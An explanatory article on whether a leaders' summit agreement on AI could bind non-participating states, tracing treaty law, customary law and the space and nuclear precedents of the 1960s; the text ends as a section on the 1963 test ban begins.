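# Could a Leaders' Summit on AI Set Rules for Other Countries? The Nuclear and Space Precedents

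## What leaders can agree at a summit, and whom it binds

In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is also an open question whether two powers could make such a rule for the 190 or so states that took no part, or would have any right to.

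A few powers could reach an agreement on military AI or frontier AI. Military AI is AI that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, planning or command, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The obvious place to reach such an agreement is a leader-level summit, a meeting of heads of state or government rather than ministers or officials. The closest precedents date from the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the first law on outer space and on the spread of nuclear weapons. Most other states later joined the resulting treaties.

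"Bind" can mean three things. A state may have a legal duty, so that breaking the rule wrongs other states and entitles them to redress. It may comply under pressure, because a stronger state would otherwise withhold chips, fuel, loans or protection. Or it may choose to follow the rule because the rule suits it. Any of these can occur without the others. A government can ignore a legal duty, and it can give way to pressure over a rule with no legal force. Legitimacy, the right to make rules for others, is a separate matter, so two powers strong enough to make every other country obey would still have to show why they should write the rule.

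### Readouts, statements and treaties

The least binding product of a summit is the readout, each government's own account of what the leaders discussed, which does not bind the other side. After the September 2026 summit, for instance, it was the White House that announced an agreement to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

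A joint statement is a single text that both governments approve. It usually contains political commitments, which are promises that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust or provoke retaliation, but it commits no legal wrong. An executive agreement, a term from American law, is an international agreement that a president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, but it binds the states concerned as much as any treaty does. Leaders can also sign a treaty that needs ratification, a later formal act by which each state consents to the treaty's terms, normally after its legislature has approved. Until it ratifies, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

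A summit text can be legally binding whatever its title. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever they call it. Judges look at the wording and the circumstances to decide whether the governments meant to create legal rights and duties. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled both ways. In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued an unsigned communiqué after a meeting in Brussels. The Court accepted in 1978 that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, but found that this one did not commit Turkey to let Greece bring their seabed dispute before the judges. In 1994 the Court ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting in Doha between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were binding.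 Bahrain's minister said he had intended only a political understanding, but the Court held that the minutes listed commitments and that he could not undo them by describing his intentions afterwards.

Even a spoken promise can be legally binding. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force unwritten ones have. Article 7 allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to perform every act involved in concluding a treaty without special authorisation. International law therefore allows two presidents to make a binding agreement on AI at a summit, provided they intend to be bound.

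### What a US president can promise without the Senate

American law is more restrictive. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. A president can avoid that vote by getting a majority of both houses of Congress to authorise an agreement, by relying on authority in an existing treaty, or by acting on the president's own constitutional powers. The last kind, called a "sole" executive agreement, is well established. Jimmy Carter's government used one in 1981 to end the hostage crisis with Iran, and the Supreme Court upheld the measures that carried it out. How far the power extends has long been disputed.

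Agreements on weapons face a further obstacle. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars the executive branch from obligating the United States to reduce or limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with new legislation. A binding ban on some class of AI weapon would almost certainly limit armaments in that sense, but lawyers could argue over whether a duty to keep humans in military decisions would.

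Acting alone, a president can order American forces to follow a rule and tell another leader about the order. This is a political commitment, which the next president can drop. Barack Obama's administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Donald Trump left the deal in 2018. If a president signed a binding text without authority under domestic law, other states could generally still treat the United States as bound. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty, and the exception in Article 46 covers only manifest violations of a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

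### Why outsiders owe nothing without consent

Treaty lawyers call a state that is not a party to a treaty a third state. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty gives a third state neither duties nor rights unless it consents. A duty arises under Article 35 only if the parties intended the treaty to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. A right arises more easily, because under Article 36 the third state's assent is presumed until it indicates otherwise. Once a third state has accepted a duty, Article 37 normally requires both its consent and the parties' consent to change or cancel that duty.

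If the United States and China signed a treaty banning all states from letting AI launch nuclear weapons, it would not bind India until India accepted the duty in writing. This would be true even if Indian ministers praised the treaty in public and India followed its terms in practice.

The LegaCarta page on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the Convention as codifying established custom. This matters because the United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. The rule that a treaty does not bind third states without their consent applies whether or not a state has joined the Convention. Jacobsson's doctoral thesis on how treaties affect outsiders, *The Antarctic Treaty System* (1998), calls this undoubtedly a basic rule of international law, though one with exceptions or qualifications.

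The International Court of Justice (1969) showed how firmly the rule that a treaty binds only states that have agreed to be bound by it holds in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed over how to divide the seabed between them. A 1958 convention set a default rule, called equidistance, that the boundary runs along the points equally far from each coast unless the states agree otherwise or there are special circumstances. Where a coast bends, this line can cut a state off from the seabed directly in front of it, and Germany objected to the result. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it had accepted the rule anyway by signing without a reservation, announcing that it meant to ratify, and citing the convention in its own claims.

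The Court rejected this. It said that only a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct" could have such an effect, and asked why Germany had not simply ratified the convention if it wanted to accept it. The judges recognised one narrow exception, called estoppel. A state cannot deny that it accepted a rule if its clear and consistent behaviour led others to rely on that acceptance and they were harmed as a result. The Court found no evidence of this in Germany's case.

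The usual way to bind other countries to a treaty is to have them join it. A state that joins a treaty negotiated by others, which is called accession, takes on the same legal duties as any other party. But a state can accede only if the treaty allows it or the states entitled to decide agree (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 15). A treaty on AI between two powers would therefore be limited to them unless its drafters opened it to others.

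Pressure can turn into legal duty when a state accedes to a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. At the Vienna conference, a group of developing countries wanted to add economic and political pressure, but had to settle for a separate declaration condemning it. A government that joins an AI treaty to avoid losing access to advanced chips is therefore still bound by it.

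### Custom

A treaty rule can bind states that never accepted the treaty if it becomes customary international law, the body of rules that bind states generally because states follow them and accept them as law. Article 38 does not prevent this. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for codifying and developing international law, explained how to identify such rules in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Identifying one requires separate evidence of two elements, a general practice and *opinio juris*, which is a state's belief that the law requires the practice (or allows it, for rules that permit something). Practice without this belief does not create a customary rule. The Commission gives the example of governments rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state, which no one thinks the law requires.

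In the North Sea cases, Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that equidistance had become customary law and so bound Germany regardless of the convention. The Court's answer is still the standard test for whether a treaty provision has become custom. The provision must be of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law. If it is, very wide and representative participation in the treaty might be enough, provided it includes the states "whose interests are specially affected". Otherwise, state practice since the treaty, including that of the specially affected states, must be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and must show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. A short period of practice does not in itself prevent a rule from becoming custom.

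Equidistance failed on almost every point. The convention made it secondary to agreement between the neighbours and let states opt out of it by reservation, which is odd for a supposed general rule. The Court called 39 ratifications and accessions respectable but hardly sufficient. The two governments cited some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but over half the states involved were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying it. There was "not a shred of evidence" that the rest thought the law compelled them, and they might have chosen equidistance because it is convenient. The judges divided eleven to six, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

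A summit rule on military AI would have a weaker claim to be customary law than the equidistance rule did. If the United States and China kept humans in military decisions because they had promised each other to, that would show only that they were keeping a promise. The International Law Commission gives particular weight to how non-parties behave, and to how parties behave towards them. The reason for a state's restraint is also hard to establish. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which the International Court of Justice quoted in 1969, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that abstaining from an act creates custom only if states abstain out of a sense of duty. A military may keep officers in charge of targeting because it does not trust the software. And if the summit text is a political commitment, the states that agreed to it regard themselves as legally free to abandon the practice,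 which counts against *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required.

The Commission defines "specially affected" states as those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of the rule, and says the phrase "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States." For a rule on foreign investment, it would look at the countries that receive capital as well as those that export it. By the same reasoning, a customary rule on AI weapons would have to take in the practice of states that expect to face such weapons as well as those that build them. This is an inference from the investment example, and no court has ruled on it. It implies that the United States and China, as major users of the technology, could probably block a customary rule on military AI but could not create a general one by themselves. Two states can form a custom between themselves,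 but it binds only those two.

A state that dislikes an emerging rule does better to object early, because silence can count as acceptance if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond and had reason to, for example because its own interests were at stake. A state that objects openly while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting afterwards, becomes a persistent objector and is not bound by the rule. It must make its objection clear and known to other governments, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest a change of mind. A state that first objects once the rule exists is still bound. The Commission does not extend the doctrine to peremptory norms, from which no state may depart. If enough states object, there is no general practice accepted as law, so no rule forms.

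### Security Council resolutions and unilateral declarations

The fastest way to give nearly every state a new duty is through the UN Security Council. By joining the UN, states agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures under Chapter VII that bind members whether or not they voted for them. These measures also override conflicting treaties, because Article 103 puts members' duties to the UN first.

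The UN Security Council usually acts on a particular conflict, but in Resolution 1540 (2004) it set general rules for all states on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A resolution on AI would need the agreement of the United States and China, which are both permanent members, plus seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain.

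A state can also bind itself legally by publicly declaring that it will do something, if it intends to be bound. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements on atmospheric testing. Governments at a summit could each make the same promise about AI to the world at large. They would not need a common treaty, though domestic law might still limit what a president can promise. The declarations would not bind other governments unless those governments clearly accepted the obligation, a rule the International Law Commission included in its 2006 guiding principles on such declarations.

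### Regimes valid for all, and the case of Antarctica

Some lawyers have argued for one more exception, under which certain treaties set up a regime valid for everyone, including states that are not parties. The best judicial support comes from a 1949 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring a claim even against a non-member state. The Court reasoned that the fifty states that founded the UN, representing the vast majority of the international community, were enough to give it a legal existence that non-members had to recognise. Recognising the legal existence of an organisation founded by most states is very different from accepting rules of conduct written by a few.

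Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the drafts on treaty law for the International Law Commission, drafted an article on this idea in 1964. It covered treaties that create general rights and duties, in the general interest, for a particular region, waterway or other area. States with authority over the area had to be parties to the treaty or consent to it. Any state outside the treaty that did not protest within a set number of years would count as having accepted it. The Commission left the article out because it doubted that states would accept such a rule, and the Vienna Convention contains nothing like it.

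The Antarctic Treaty is the usual test case. Twelve countries whose scientists had worked in or around Antarctica signed it on 1 December 1959, among them the United States and the Soviet Union. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bars new territorial claims while it is in force and opens all stations to inspection. It would lose much of its point if a country outside the treaty could build a missile base there. To address that risk, each party undertakes in Article X, reproduced in the British *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*, "to exert appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes.

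"No one" in Article X includes third states, but the article places a duty only on the parties, who promise to put pressure on outsiders. In the terms used above, it is a clause about pressure. Jacobsson concluded that some treaties may create regimes valid for all, but that the Antarctic Treaty is not in itself one of them. In her view, certain of its provisions do bind everyone, because the international community has accepted them as custom. Whether a provision binds an outsider therefore depends on the two elements of custom and the North Sea test.

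An agreement on AI would fit the idea less well than Antarctica does. Waldock's version depended on a defined area and the consent of the states with authority over it. AI models run on computers in territory that states already govern, and no small group of powers has a prior claim to regulate what happens there.

Most parties to the Antarctic Treaty joined later, by accession. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties, up from the original twelve. Despite this growth, Malaysia disputed the treaty's legitimacy. From 1983 it led a campaign at the UN General Assembly against what it saw as a club of rich and powerful states managing a continent that belonged to all mankind. Malaysia objected to who made the decisions, and it could be right about that even if the decisions were good. It acceded in 2011 on terms it had criticised, under which a state that joins gets no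 vote until it carries out substantial scientific research in Antarctica.

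## How two space powers set the first rules for space, and what became of them, 1957–2026

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957 without asking any country for permission to pass overhead. An aircraft on the same route would have needed permission from every country below it, because each state has full sovereignty over its airspace. No treaty fixed the height at which airspace ends. No government protested about Sputnik or about the first American satellite, Explorer 1, launched four months later.

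American officials were pleased because they were planning spy satellites and wanted a precedent for flying them over Soviet territory. Four days after the launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by establishing the freedom of space.

Whether the other governments accepted a rule by staying silent is debatable. They all knew about Sputnik, but they may have had little reason to object, since both powers had announced their satellites as part of an international year of scientific research and hardly anyone could have done anything about a satellite anyway. But the silence lasted for years, through many launches that had little to do with science. The Soviet Union did object to American spy satellites, but its complaint was about the spying, not the passage overhead. Manfred Lachs,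 a Polish lawyer who chaired the UN's legal talks on space and later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought the silence was enough. In his dissent in the North Sea cases, he cited free passage through space as an example of law that had formed remarkably quickly, because the launching states asked no permission and the others did not protest.

### The promises of 1963

Rules on weapons took longer to agree. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration*, the United States proposed international checks on rocket tests in 1957, but the Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile, refused. In September 1960 Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the new Antarctic Treaty to space. The Soviet Union would not limit space to peaceful uses unless the United States also gave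 up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments thought giving up those bases would upset the military balance.

The deadlock ended in 1963. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and Moscow then stopped linking an agreement on space to the bases. On 19 September Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, said the United States had no intention of stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. On 17 October the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which welcomed both statements and called on all states to keep such weapons out of space. The resolution was only a recommendation and didn't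 provide for checking compliance. Washington supported it because American officials judged that their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

Other governments wanted the two powers to come to terms. A U.S. Department of State paper from the summer of 1963 noted this feeling among UN members and recommended approaching Moscow before the next session of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which then had 28 members and worked by consensus. Another reason it gave for haste was that the committee's Austrian chairman, Franz Matsch, had begun his own talks with the Soviets and might propose compromises that did not suit the United States.

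Two disagreements delayed a general statement of principles. The Soviet Union wanted to ban spy satellites and to reserve space for governments, which would have shut out the American companies that were starting to build communications satellites. By late 1963 the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites and dropped the first demand. The two sides settled the second by agreeing that companies could operate in space if a state authorised and supervised them.

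On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles as Resolution 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled most of the text between themselves, and both promised to respect the principles. The declaration states that space is free for all states to explore and use, that no state may claim it, and that governments are responsible for what their nationals do there. The People's Republic of China had no vote, because the government in Taiwan then held China's seat at the UN.

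### The drafts of 1966

Turning the principles into a treaty took another three years. The committee's legal talks made no progress in 1965. In *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, Gaither blamed Soviet unwillingness to make new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War. But in May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and on 16 June both governments submitted drafts. In the letter accompanying the American draft, Goldberg (1966), Stevenson's successor at the UN, asked for the legal sub-committee to meet on 12 July.

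The sub-committee met on that day. According to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), it held fifteen meetings in just over three weeks and examined both drafts and other members' proposals on particular articles. The two powers already agreed on the most important prohibitions. A United Nations record of the debate shows that both drafts would ban weapons of mass destruction, military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies. The drafts differed mainly in scope, since the American one covered only celestial bodies and the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope.

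The Soviets also wanted any country that let one space power track satellites from its territory to offer the same facilities to the others. Goldberg objected on behalf of the countries that would have to host the stations. According to the United Nations record, he said that the number of space powers was growing, so the duty on other countries would grow without limit and discourage them from joining the treaty. In the final text, Article X only requires parties to consider requests to observe space flights "on a basis of equality", and leaves the terms to agreement between the states concerned. When Brazil ratified the treaty in 1969, it put on record that it read the article as requiring such an agreement.

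The rest of the committee influenced what the treaty said about equality and benefits, but had very little influence on which weapons it banned. Developing countries secured a prominent place in the first article for the principle that space activity should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. The Soviet Union proposed adding "without discrimination of any kind" to the freedom to explore. The words were included, although Britain's delegate, according to the United Nations record, did not fully understand what they meant there or why the treaty needed them. India and several others wanted to reserve all of outer space for peaceful purposes, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept that, since both had military satellites.

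The two sides settled the last disputes in private talks in New York that autumn. The Americans had wanted stations on the Moon to be open to other countries at all times, but Article XII allows visits "on a basis of reciprocity" and after reasonable notice. They had also wanted a firm duty to report on activities there, and got a promise to inform the UN "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Negotiators were still discussing how to define outer space at the end of November, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, and the finished treaty has no definition.

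The General Assembly commended the text of the Outer Space Treaty by acclamation on 19 December 1966. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none.

### What the treaty requires

Article I gives every state the right to explore and use space on an equal basis, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a country that lands first cannot keep others away. It also requires exploration and use to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but sets no share of profits or technology that a space power must hand over.

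Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by "any other means". A government cannot acquire part of the Moon by occupying it, however long it stays. The article does not mention extracted ore or ice, and governments have argued ever since about whether the ban covers them.

Article IV, which contains the arms control provisions, bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, including in orbit around the Earth and on celestial bodies. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any weapon, although military personnel may take part in peaceful work. Article IV does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit, military satellites, or missiles that pass through space on their way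 to a target. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system designed to carry a warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The US government decided that these tests did not break the treaty.

Article VI turns the 1963 compromise about companies into a legal duty. A state is responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise the company and keep supervising it. This is stricter than general international law, under which a government is not normally responsible for private conduct. If a company breaks the treaty's rules, other parties can raise the matter with its government.

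Each power gave up less than the list of prohibitions suggests. Bombs in orbit would have been expensive, hard to control and less accurate than missiles on the ground, and neither government had firm plans for a military base on the Moon. Their promise not to claim any of the Moon was a more interesting concession. The United States made it in January 1967, two and a half years before landing people there, and the Soviet Union made it while still trying to get there first.

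States without space programmes gained an equal right to go to space later and an assurance that other states would not have claimed territory there first. Article VII also entitled them to compensation for damage from falling objects, but only if they joined, because it makes the launching state liable to "another State Party". This gave even countries with no interest in spaceflight a reason to ratify.

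The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty on 1 January 2025. Latvia acceded that May and Malaysia ratified in October, 58 years after signing, which brought the total to 118. Other states also joined late. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States in the exploration*, the Dutch government's register, shows that China acceded in 1983, thirteen years after launching its first satellite, and North Korea in 2009. About 75 UN members have still not joined. The Secure World Foundation (2025) found that even 18 members of the UN's own space committee had not joined, a count made before Malaysia ratified. Iran is the most important state outside the treaty. It signed in 1967 but never ratified, and it has launched satellites on its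 own rockets since 2009.

### Instant custom

Two years before the treaty, the lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that the General Assembly might already have made binding law. Customary law is usually said to require two elements, state practice and the belief that the law requires that practice. In his 1965 article *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: "Instant" International Customary Law?*, Cheng argued that only the belief creates the rule. He treated practice as evidence of that belief, normally needed because states rarely say outright what they believe. If all states clearly stated the belief on a single day, the rule would exist from that day. A unanimous resolution could therefore record a new custom without any prior practice, provided the wording and circumstances showed that governments meant to recognise law rather than make a recommendation.

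States may not have considered themselves legally bound by Resolution 1962. It says that they "should be guided by" its principles, which is weaker than saying that the law obliges them. Governments also know that General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a vote in favour is poor evidence that a state considers itself under a duty. The two powers later negotiated a treaty containing the same principles, which suggests that they did not think the resolution had already made them law.

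Courts and codifiers have mostly disagreed with Cheng. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that custom could form quickly but still required extensive state practice. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, it treated states' attitude to General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what they believed the law to be, but also looked for practice. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that custom cannot form instantly. Cheng's idea has survived in a weaker form, in which a clear and unanimous statement by governments can greatly reduce the amount of practice needed.

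The freedom to orbit does not depend on the stronger version, since satellites had been crossing borders for six years by the time of the Declaration. The ban on claiming territory is harder to establish as custom, because the only practice to point to is that states have not made claims. Article II is at least worded as a general rule. It says that outer space "is not subject to national appropriation", whereas Article IV begins "States Parties to the Treaty undertake". But wording alone cannot bind a state that has not joined the treaty, and the parties' good behaviour proves little, since they may only be keeping their promise. For example, American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969 and Congress wrote into law that it was not a claim of territory, but the United States was already a party by then. As more states join a treaty, fewer are left outside it to show whether its rule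 has become custom. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter.

The limited evidence suggests that the ban on claiming territory in space has become customary law. The Assembly endorsed it unanimously in 1961 and again in 1963. Every state that has launched a satellite on its own rocket has since joined the treaty, except Iran, which has made no claim. The states whose interests the rule specially affects are therefore nearly all in favour. Most space lawyers conclude that non-parties have a legal duty not to claim territory in space, and that seems right for the Moon and the planets. The ban on orbiting nuclear weapons has similar support in votes and accessions, but hardly any non-party has been capable of breaking it, so the case that it is customary law rests almost entirely on what governments have said.

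### The claim to the orbit above the equator

On 3 December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries challenged the ban in the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, circles at the same rate as the Earth rotates, so it stays over one point on the equator. This makes the orbit valuable for communications, but it has room for only a limited number of satellites.

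The equatorial states said that the orbit depended on the Earth's gravity and was a scarce natural resource, and that they were free to treat it as theirs because outer space had no legal definition. They also complained that developing countries had lacked the scientific advice to understand what they were agreeing to in the treaty. The claim to the orbit was legally weak. Ecuador and Uganda had already joined the treaty. Colombia had not, but it was a UN member when the Assembly adopted the 1963 principles unanimously, and it signed the treaty in 1967. Its objection in 1976 came too late to make it a persistent objector. The complaint about expertise was stronger, because the two powers had written most of the treaty and knew far more about orbits than the other countries negotiating it.

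Other governments kept rejecting the claim while Colombia was outside the treaty. In 2015, seventeen states said they could not recognise claims based on the Bogotá Declaration, in a statement in the records of the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions. This is better evidence of customary law than how the treaty's parties treat each other, because Colombia had no treaty duty to respect Article II. Croatia, one of the seventeen, was also outside the treaty until 2023. The evidence is still modest, because refusing to recognise a claim is not the same as saying that customary law forbids it.

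Colombia finally ratified the treaty in March 2024, attaching a declaration that its segment of the orbit "is part of Colombia" and that nothing in the treaty contradicted this. Overheid.nl lists ten objections during 2025, from Germany, France, Canada, the Netherlands, Britain, Sweden, the United States, Russia, Japan and Mexico. Several called the declaration a reservation, meaning an attempt to change the treaty's effect for one party, and said it was incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Russia and Mexico said it had no legal effect. Washington and Moscow were still defending the rule they had drafted together, even during the war in Ukraine. Both also wanted Colombia in the treaty, and none of the objecting states refused treaty relations with it over the dispute.

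The equatorial states gradually turned their claim to sovereignty into a demand for fair access. They gained from this when ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a plan that set aside at least one orbital position for every member country. Kenya joined the treaty in 1984 and Indonesia in 2002.

### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The UN committee tried to go further in 1979 with the Moon Agreement. It declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international regime for mining once it becomes feasible, with the benefits shared equitably. The committee, including both superpowers, agreed on the text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. But by the committee's count, only 17 states were parties in January 2025, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Saudi Arabia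 had withdrawn in January 2024.

In the United States, space enthusiasts and companies campaigned against the agreement because it would have put future mining under a regime whose terms nobody knew. An executive order of April 2020 told the Secretary of State to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary law. States remain persistent objectors by objecting in this way, but the United States probably did not need to, since 17 parties, none of them a major space power, could not turn a treaty into general custom. The agreement's failure also counts against a broad reading of Cheng, because delegates let the text through the Assembly without a vote and their governments then declined to accept it.

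Six months after that order, on 13 October 2020, the United States and seven other countries founded the Artemis Accords, according to NASA's history of them. The Accords are political commitments on how to behave on the Moon and elsewhere in space. Most of them restate the Outer Space Treaty or add detail on sharing data and helping astronauts in distress. Two points are contentious. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation under Article II of the treaty, and they provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others should coordinate before approaching. Critics say countries could use these provisions to gain ownership of the best sites by placing equipment there, though the Accords require the zones to be temporary and to respect free access.

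Governments have joined the Artemis Accords quickly. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) reports that Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had brought the total to 76 by late September 2026. Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Albania and Côte d'Ivoire do not appear in the Dutch register of parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so they have made a political promise to follow principles they have not accepted as treaty law. Australia, a founding signatory of the Accords, is also a party to the Moon Agreement and has to reconcile the two.

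China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* describes the station's cooperation organisation as China's equivalent of the Accords. It has attracted far fewer governments, and some countries, such as Thailand, have joined both projects. The rivalry affects how Article II of the Outer Space Treaty can be interpreted, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by looking at how its parties apply it, when that practice shows they agree on its meaning. The practice of the 77 signatories carries weight, but it cannot settle the meaning for China and Russia, which are also parties to the treaty and have not accepted the Accords.

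The UN committee has trouble agreeing even on wording. The Secure World Foundation reports that at the committee's June 2026 session, China and several other delegations insisted on keeping explicit references to developing countries in its documents, and members rejected every alternative wording proposed.

### Anti-satellite tests and nuclear weapons in orbit

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. China had done something similar in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth, and asked other countries to promise the same. That December the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make this commitment.

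The resolution passed by a large majority, but of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted for it. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Russia and China objected that the resolution left states free to develop and keep the weapons, which suited a country that had already finished its tests. Nearly forty governments have now promised not to conduct such tests, though the United States is the only one of them that had ever destroyed a satellite this way. The resolution has created pressure and some voluntary restraint, but without the other three testing states it has not produced a customary ban. The United States bound itself first, as it and the Soviet Union had in 1963, but this time the other powers did not follow.

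The older weapons ban came into question in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the duty in Article IV not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. On 24 April thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said that the treaty already banned such weapons and that the Council should call for keeping all weapons out of space. An amendment to that effect, which China supported, had failed just before the vote.

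All parties remain bound by the treaty despite the veto, so Russia still has a legal duty under Article IV not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The veto stopped the Council from reaffirming that duty and from extending it to developing weapons for that purpose, which Article IV does not mention. It also exposed a gap in verification that the drafters had knowingly left. Article XII provides for visits only to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies. American tracking could detect a launch in 1963 and can follow a satellite far more closely today, but it cannot easily establish what is inside one.

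### Why other states accepted the rules

When the treaty opened for signature, only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets. Niger ratified in April 1967 and Sierra Leone in July, both ahead of the two superpowers. The two countries gave up nothing they could have done, and they gained a claim to compensation and a say in the law of space, which they might one day want to use. Governments in that position needed little persuading, so hardly anyone had to threaten sanctions or offer fuel and technology to bring countries in.

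The order of ratification also helped. Under Article XIV, the treaty could not take effect for anyone until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, so no other state could be bound before the drafters were. The treaty also banned all its parties from stationing nuclear weapons in space, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed a year later, let some parties keep nuclear weapons and barred the rest from acquiring them. Any inequality lay in who had written the space treaty and who could afford to use the freedoms in it. The equatorial states complained about both, but they could not say that the drafters had exempted themselves.

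Later proposals would have required the most capable states to give up more. The Moon Agreement would have made the countries best placed to mine the Moon share what they found, and joining the test moratorium would have meant Russia, China and India giving up a way of attacking American satellites. By then these countries knew what they stood to lose, and they refused. In 1967 the interests at stake were mostly hypothetical, and nearly every country had accepted the rule by the time China, India and Japan became space powers.

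The rules have also had few hard tests, because following them has required governments to give up little. No government has yet had a mine on the Moon to defend under Article II, and the Soviet Union and the United States did not much want the orbiting bombs they gave up. Leaving is easy too, since Article XVI lets any party withdraw on a year's notice, but the Dutch register lists no withdrawals.

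## How Washington and Moscow drafted nuclear rules for other states, 1963–1970

American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty (also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty) in Moscow over ten days in July 1963. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. No other government took part in the talks, but any state could join, and more than a hundred signed within a few months. Fallout from earlier tests had alarmed people in many countries, and very few of the new signatories could have tested a weapon anyway.

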